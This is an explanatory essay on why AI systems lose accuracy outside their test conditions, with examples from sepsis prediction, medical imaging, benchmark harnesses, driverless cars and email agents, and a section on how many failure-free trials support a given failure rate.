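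An AI system can itself change the conditions it operates in. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient becomes more likely to count as a case, and the alert looks correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed similar to past rates after the four health systems they studied introduced the model, which is some evidence against a large effect.

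People can also change what counts as the right answer. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing staff its scores, then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

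The model's AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train it, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 under one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The patients and scores were the same each time, so a hospital can't judge the model until it decides which definition matches the patients it wants to find.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so it would be the same in both rows of the alarm table.

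### Accidental cues

A model may rely on a cue that predicts the outcome in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Such a model would do well on archived images, but in use, many of the spots it classified would not yet have been marked by a doctor.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a subtler cue in chest X-rays, the hospital system each image came from. They trained a neural network on images from two systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1% of the NIH images. The network scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images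 from Indiana.

Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital system separately, where knowing the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two systems, so the images contained enough information to distinguish them.

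To test this explanation, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital system, keeping the overall pneumonia rate constant and changing only how the cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score on the original hospitals improved, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network learned to use the hospital as a clue because the rates differed. A developer who saw only the tests from the original hospitals would have preferred the training set with unequal rates, even though it was the worse one.

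### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that accidental cues in the data are not the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. For instance, if dangerous moles in the training images are always both large and dark, a model that relies on size and a model that relies on colour can get the same score, but they would classify a small dark mole differently.

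Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point for training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten copies of an eye-disease model also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The match between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same for two of these copies on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the new one.

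The researchers also made 100 versions of a language model, based on BERT, that scores how similar two sentences are. All had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

The differences between copies were usually much smaller than the effect of the changed conditions. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while two copies one standard deviation above and below the average would differ by about five points. Underspecification matters mainly because it limits what a validation covers. If a hospital tests one copy of a model on its own camera, the results may not apply to the next copy, even if the vendor trained it on the same data and reports the same score.

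### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these causes can operate together in real use. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-documented example. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The test covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

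Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so the alerts gave doctors little new information.

The gap of 13 to 20 points is partly due to differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than only to a loss of performance in a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after treatment began, so the model got no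 credit for flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but measured something different. Epic had shown that the model could predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals needed it to find sepsis that clinicians had not yet recognised.

The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Tuttle and colleagues list outside evaluations of the model's first version, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

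Epic released the second version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all done so. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, roughly double the first version's share. In August 2025, however, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

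The new version still needs local testing. Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would lower sensitivity there to about 42%, although no model could have given much warning in that first hour.

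High overall AUCs can also hide weak performance on the patients who matter most. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below seriously ill inpatients is easy and raises the overall AUC, much as mixing two hospitals did for the pneumonia network, but it doesn't help a doctor on a ward.

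### The setup around the model

A test result applies to a model together with the software and people around it. For general-purpose models, developers call the surrounding software a harness. It controls what text the model receives, what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day, depending on the harness.

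ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The other harness used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, but the gap in scores remains when this setting is the same.

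| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Reducing the effort from maximum to low lowered performance by 45 percentage points with the standard harness, but by less than one point with OpenAI's features. An organisation that tested a lower effort setting in one harness could therefore be badly wrong about its effect in the other. The better setup here included compaction, which Yue blames for her agent's lost instruction.

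Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect of retained reasoning and compaction on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake and that the proper comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The standard harness is the fairer test for choosing between models. A company that will use OpenAI's features may learn more from the higher score, but it has no reason to expect that score if its own software discards the model's earlier reasoning.

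Hospital software can also change the results of a model that nobody has altered. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so many hospitals mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, instead of using one score per patient, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. When they also simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, it fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms blocked later, correct alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting because it reduces the number of alerts. Muting may make the system easier to tolerate but less useful, so a hospital has to test the model with the muting settings it plans to use.

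An AI system's performance also depends on its users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in laboratory tests, but volunteers who consulted them got worse results than with a Google search. The article attributes the difference to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. The laboratory figure measures accuracy with a well-prepared description of a case, whereas a worried person may leave out an important symptom.

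### Why a failure can be silent

The nurses in Thailand knew about every image the system rejected, but the sepsis model at Michigan gave no alert for the 1,709 cases it missed, so those patients looked the same on the screen as healthy ones. Researchers found the misses only by going back through the records.

Wrong answers can be as hard to notice as missing ones. A language model builds its reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far, so its sentences are fluent even when it has learned nothing reliable about the subject. Developers can train a model to express doubt or decline to answer, but this behaviour is also learned and may fail on inputs unlike those in the training data.

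A classifier's confidence score may not fall when conditions change. Many classifiers add up the evidence for one answer over another into a number z and convert it into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose z is 2 for a typical image, which gives a confidence of 88%. If strange lighting triples the values of the features that the classifier relies on, z becomes 6 and the confidence rises to 99.8%. The formula measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer and doesn't account for how familiar the input is. Unusual inputs can also lower the confidence, so a drop is worth investigating, but steady or rising confidence is weak evidence that the classifier is handling the new conditions well.

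The pneumonia networks' predicted risks became misleading when the networks were used on patients from another institution. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with actual risk, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and used on NIH patients, so large differences in predicted risk corresponded to tiny differences in actual risk. It was 10.4 for a network trained at the NIH and used at Mount Sinai, an error in the opposite direction, and staff would have seen ordinary-looking percentages in both cases.

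A successful demonstration may not expose such errors. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a system can reach level 7 of 9 on the US military's scale for new technology by working as a prototype in an operational environment, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. They make a general argument and do not measure this, but it fits the medical cases, where researchers found the failures through studies designed to look for them. Monitoring for drift after deployment can also help, though it requires some way to find out the correct answers.

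### Systems that keep working

Some AI systems perform well in new conditions, so assuming that performance always drops can mean rejecting good tools. Deep-learning screening for diabetic eye disease later did well in practice. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in a national screening programme, reported that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists, and correctly cleared about as many healthy patients as they did. The programme still referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, some because of ungradable images or poor vision, so good accuracy didn't eliminate extra visits.

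In the study by Zech and colleagues, two of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals showed no significant drop. A network trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.725 on images from Indiana. One trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a real drop of several points could have gone undetected. Each network did significantly worse on images from the other's hospital.

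The evidence on the second version of Epic's model is firmer. Without local adjustment, it reached a per-patient AUC of 0.86 in the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, matching the top of Epic's own range. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in its weekly performance from March to August 2024, though five and a half months may be too short to see one.

More capable models also tend to lose less performance when conditions change. BiT lost about 31 points to heavy pixelation, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on games designed to be unfamiliar. With OpenAI's features, it finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

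## How to write down the conditions a system must handle

An AI system moved to a new setting may lose most of its accuracy or almost none. To guess which, a buyer has to compare the system's test conditions with the conditions in which people will use it, and this requires a written description of both. Makers of automated cars faced this problem early, since a car that drives well on a dry motorway may be dangerous on a snowy lane. They call such a description an operational design domain.

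### From cars to aircraft and medical devices

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions, such as place, time of day, weather and kind of road, for which engineers designed a particular driving feature. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses the same definition in its inquiries. Each feature has its own domain, so the same car can have one domain for motorway driving and another for parking.

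The levels differ partly in who must act when the car is about to leave its domain. A Level 2 feature can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. A Level 3 feature drives by itself inside its domain and signals a person to take over when it is about to leave. A Level 4 feature must bring the car to a safe state without a person's help. Only a Level 5 feature would have no restricted domain.

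ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a common vocabulary for the conditions an automated vehicle must handle. It sorts them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Whoever writes the list of conditions must also say how to treat anything it leaves out. If the list mentions dry and wet roads but not snow, a cautious reader will treat snow as excluded, but others may assume the vehicle can handle it.

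The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the idea to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the operational design domain of the machine-learning component, which engineers describe by the range and distribution of the component's inputs. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, the system's operating conditions might be "daylight approaches to paved runways". The component's domain would specify distances, angles and brightness levels, and how often they occur together. The distribution matters because a developer could otherwise claim to cover visibility from one to ten kilometres with a dataset made up almost entirely of clear days.

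Medical devices have an intended-use statement. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. Its statement named the disease and its severity, limited use to adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and specified one camera model. That is fairly precise, but writing a similar statement would not have alerted Google to the poor light and slow connections that its own system would face in Thai clinics.

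Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that an "intended purpose" is too vague to test against. They imagine a knife intended for cutting vegetables that fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly stops working outside the kitchen. They would instead ask how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. A tester can draw random cases from that description, and two outsiders who read it should agree on what counts as a case. For an email agent, a tester can't draw cases from "manages email" but can draw them from "a request from a random employee on a random working day, run on a copy of that employee's mailbox". Doms works for TÜV Austria, a product certification company that could sell such tests, but this doesn't affect the argument. The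 European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) also lists failing to define the target domain, the conditions a system must handle, or defining it wrongly, as a cause of test data that don't represent real use.

### Situations nobody has thought of

A written domain can include only conditions that somebody thought of. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with this problem. It covers harm that occurs when no part of a system is broken but its design or abilities are inadequate for a situation, including situations caused by foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The examples here apply the standard to an email agent.

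| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the agent waits for approval in a small mailbox | Area 2: the developers know that compaction can drop an instruction |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tried the agent on mail in Welsh, but it would cope | Area 3: nobody has noticed that a phone can't stop the agent |

Developers make Area 2 smaller by changing the design or restricting its use. They make Area 3 smaller by searching for hazards they don't yet know about, for example by testing in varied conditions and studying near misses. Finding a hazard only moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, so the system is no safer until somebody acts on the discovery. Searching cannot prove that Area 3 is empty, and the standard asks for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

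A hazard can be known to some people and unknown to others. The programmers who wrote the compaction step knew that it discards text, but a user who sees only a chat window may not. If Yue's diagnosis of her deleted mail is right, the hazard was in Area 2 for the programmers and in Area 3 for her. A written domain is useful partly because it passes this knowledge from the people who build a system to the people who use it.

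### Four steps, worked for an email agent

An organisation can turn these ideas into a short procedure without adopting any of the standards.

1. List the attributes of real use that could affect performance. Logs, complaints, the manual and conversations with users will suggest more of them than a meeting of managers.
2. For each attribute, write down which values someone has tested, and who did it. A supplier's test counts for less if the supplier used different software or data.
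3. Mark the values that nobody has tested and those that the supplier excludes.
4. For each gap, choose whether to test the condition, exclude it, restrict what the system can do in it, or detect it in operation.

The table works through the steps for an agent like Yue's. Its third column records what the toy inbox could show.

| Attribute | Real use | Tested, and by whom | Gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
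| Mailbox size | Large | Small only, by the user | Real size untested | Test on a dummy mailbox of the real size |
| Length of history | Long enough to trigger compaction | Short only, by the user | Long sessions untested | Detect compaction and pause the agent |
| Permission to delete | Yes, after approval | Agent waited for approval, by the user | Untested with real mail | Restrict the agent to moving mail into a holding folder |
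| How instructions are stored | Typed into the chat | Typed into the chat, by the user, presumably without compaction | Survival through compaction untested | Exclude rules that exist only in the chat; keep them in a permanent file |
| Remote stop | From a phone | Not tested | Entirely untested | Test it while the agent is busy |

The toy inbox test covered only one of the table's five conditions of real use, permission, and only with mail that nobody would miss. The developers may have tested some of the others, so a buyer should ask them before repeating the work. A real table would need more rows, including one for the model version.

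A table with one row per attribute can miss failures that need two conditions at once. By Yue's account, the failure needed both a long history and a rule that had been typed into the chat instead of saved in a permanent file. Five attributes with two values each can combine in 32 ways. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of values together, though they may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

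The best choice depends on the gap. Testing suits conditions that are common and easy to reproduce. Exclusion is quick but gives up part of the benefit. In the earlier example of 300 successes on short documents, excluding long ones would lower the expected failure rate from 2.8% (assuming even odds that the system performs the same on both) to 0.33%. Someone would then have to handle the long documents, one in ten, another way. An organisation that excludes every untested condition in writing is undertrusting the system, and an agent limited to small mailboxes is useless to a person who wants one because their mailbox is huge.

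Restricting an agent's permissions also limits harm from conditions missing from the table. An agent that can only move mail to a holding folder may still move the wrong messages, but the user can put them back whether the cause was compaction, a strange attachment or something nobody anticipated. So it usually makes sense to settle the permission row first and then see how much testing the other rows still need.

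### Tesla drivers outside the recommended conditions

Excluding a condition works only if something keeps people from using the system in it. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Tesla classes it as Level 2, and the owner's manual warned that it had limitations off limited-access highways and in conditions such as rain, snow or ice. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes a close review of 191 crashes that involved Autopilot or related features. Investigators set aside 85 because of outside causes or poor information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be use in conditions covered by the manual's warnings. In about half, the driver responded too little or too late, and this was the main factor.

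NHTSA ended that investigation in April 2024 with a larger count. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies 467 relevant crashes among 956 reports. In 211, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in low traction, such as on a wet road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function. NHTSA found that drivers had engaged Autopilot in low traction, outside Tesla's recommendations, and that its controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention and used it appropriately. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also criticises the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

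The counts are good evidence that a warning in a manual doesn't keep people inside a domain, but weaker evidence that leaving the domain was the main danger. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 145 low-traction crashes and 14 in the 211 frontal ones. The 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles in the 2022 review all happened on controlled-access highways, so even a strictly enforced rule about road types would not have prevented them. People also skid on wet roads without Autopilot. The true crash rate is uncertain because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash.

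Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 and changed their software to improve warnings and controls. The company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). After crashes in cars that already had the new software, NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October 2026 shows no end to that inquiry.

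Two other investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla feature that still requires a supervising driver. One began in October 2025 and covers reported traffic violations in 2.88 million cars. The other is about poor visibility and now covers about 3.2 million cars. Not every investigation leads to a recall. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that moves cars around parking areas. NHTSA closed it because the incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had issued fixes.

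### What should happen at the boundary

A system that reaches the edge of its domain can refuse to continue, hand over to a person, or carry on with reduced function. An email agent could decline to start on a mailbox larger than any testers had tried, stop partway and ask its user what to do, or lose its permission to move mail and only make suggestions. Any of these is acceptable because mail can wait. A car at 70 miles an hour can't simply refuse to continue, so its designers have to plan a way for it to stop safely.

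The visibility investigation shows how a handover can come too late. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 but has not yet decided whether there is a defect. Nine crashes also can't show how often the detection works.

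Any buyer of an AI system could adapt the questions that NHTSA sent Tesla in July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks in which conditions the system recognises poor visibility and stays engaged, in which it recognises poor visibility and hands over to the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It also asks how long each step takes, from when the view is first obscured to the alert and the handover.

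Those delays add up. Suppose dust hides a stopped lorry until a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 150 metres, or five seconds, away. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the problem and sound an alert, and the driver takes two more to understand it and brake, 30 metres remain. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, so the car hits the lorry at roughly 22 metres per second. An alert when the car entered the dust, before the lorry was visible, could have prevented the crash. A handover therefore has to start when conditions get worse, because the person may have too little time once a hazard appears.

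Handing control to a human supervisor may fail even when it happens early. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, note that human supervisors are often ineffective because of confusing interfaces, dependence on the automation, fatigue and loss of practice. If a system hands over only the hardest cases, the supervisor may have to handle them after months without practice on easier ones.

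Some out-of-range conditions are easier for a system to detect than others. Ordinary software can count the messages in a mailbox or detect that compaction has started. This check belongs outside the model, because after compaction an agent's context window may not show that an instruction is missing. Glare or an unusual kind of request is harder to detect, since the detector may be a model that learned from examples and can fail on inputs unlike them. The European Defence Agency recommends such detection as one safeguard among several. A stricter detector will catch more bad inputs but also reject more usable ones.

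A detector that examines one input at a time will miss changes that leave each input looking normal. A hospital might start ordering lactate tests for every new patient, as in the earlier sepsis example, or inputs might suddenly arrive in much larger numbers.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

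Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat one as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. During a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The company says the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. It eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

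Suppose 20 remote assistants answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they answer 40 a minute. Cars wait only briefly if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour it contains 600 requests, and the next car to join will wait 15 minutes, probably blocking other cars.

Waymo's operating domain could have listed dark traffic signals and truthfully marked them "tested". The missing attribute was how many cars would need help at the same time. Listing the average frequency of each situation would also have hidden the problem, because a power cut makes a rare event happen to hundreds of cars at once. A company with 500 email agents could have a similar problem if a software update made them all ask the same administrator for approval at the same time.

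This account comes largely from Waymo, which gave no figures for the requests or the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account supports overload as an explanation, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from having too few assistants and how much from managing the queue poorly.

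When a car can't finish a trip, J3016 says it should reach a stable, stopped state called a "minimal risk condition". Smith has also argued for years that this condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, if a car awaiting remote help pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, the system is arguably Level 3, not Level 4. His argument applies beyond cars, because a promise that a system "stops safely" is incomplete unless the domain specifies where it stops and what that blocks.

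Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also changes the system. Past crossings that a person confirmed are weaker evidence of how the cars will perform without confirmation, so the row for dark signals needs testing again.

### Systems with no fixed domain

A car's domain is limited to driving, but people use a general-purpose language model for poems, contracts and database queries, so listing the conditions it must handle may seem pointless. Kroll and Berzins point out that the specification of a machine-learning system is often only implicit in its data, and that no practical dataset covers every event in an open world. They ask what anyone could verify or validate the system against without an explicit specification.

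For many uses, the organisation that deploys the model can supply the specification. Suppose a company uses a model to draft replies in English to existing customers who ask about their bills. The model can read invoices but can't issue refunds, and an employee sends each reply. A tester can draw cases from last month's billing messages, even though the model can do many other things. The developer's general test results provide evidence for some rows of the company's table, and the company has to fill in the rest.

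This answer works best where the organisation controls what goes in and what the system may do. Customers will still stray from the subject, and a billing assistant will eventually get a question about divorce law. An organisation that can't limit the topics can often still limit the system's actions. Kroll and Berzins suggest setting bounds within which any behaviour the system has learned would be safe, though they caution that such guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to check. For instance, an agent without permission to send mail can't send a bad message, unless it has another way to send one.

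A public chatbot that only gives advice has few permissions to take away, so limiting its actions does little to make it safer. Its developer can sample real conversations and publish results by subject, which is better than publishing a single score. But a person who asks about an unusual clause in a lease can't easily tell whether the tests included anything like it.

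## How much test evidence justifies reliance

Testers can use a written domain to choose which conditions to try, but not to decide how many cases to run in each. Sixty successful cases may be plenty for a system that moves mail between folders but far too few for one that pays invoices. The number depends on the failure rate the user can tolerate, and for a test without failures it can be calculated with one line of algebra.

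### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and each test case is an independent random draw from the conditions of use. The probability that the system passes n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%. So if a system passes 299 cases in a row, either its failure rate is below 1% or something happened that had less than a one in twenty chance. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate.

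Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the number of trials for any failure rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers come from n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the failure rate. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

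For the 300 successes on short documents in the earlier example, the limit is about 1%, three times the expected failure rate of 0.33%. The expected rate is a best guess that depends on a prior, while the limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Someone who would be badly hurt if the system failed more often than expected should use the limit.

Even when the test uses a 95% confidence level, the chance that a system that passes is good can be much lower than 95%. Suppose a buyer tests 100 systems on 299 cases each, and 95 of the systems fail on 1% of cases while the other five never fail. About five of the bad systems will pass every case by luck, so roughly half of the systems that pass will be bad. The 95% level is a convention. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 69 successes without a failure at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components,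 and 459 at 99%.

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more trials. There must now be less than a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none if the true failure rate is p, which requires about 4.7/p trials.

| Failures seen | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

For a tester who has already run 300 cases, one failure raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The increase is modest, but the tester has to decide in advance how many cases to run and how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 299 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, approving the system if there are no more failures, will approve a system with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again after each failure is worse. If a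 developer responds to each failure with a change that doesn't improve the system and then begins a new run of 299, a system with a 1% failure rate will eventually pass, after about 20 attempts on average.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on 0.5% of cases has half the failure rate that a 1% standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about one in 5,800. An organisation that treats a failed test as proof of a bad system will place too little trust in many useful ones. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer, though it costs more.

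### How many miles show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

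That is the easiest version of the problem. Estimating a similar fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Tests based on more common events take far less driving. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers did. Larger safety improvements also take much less driving to show. By the same formula, showing a halved fatality rate would take about 1.1 billion miles, a tenth of the distance required for a 20% improvement.

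Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of 275 million, but not without a death. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either, but the human rate counts deaths whoever caused them, so a fair comparison has to include both. Two deaths in 271 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million. That is below the human rate of 1.09, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.3, so the true rate could be higher than the human one. The human rate is also a national figure that includes motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

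The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which implies about three crashes where 58 would be expected. Even the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can reproduce them from public crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

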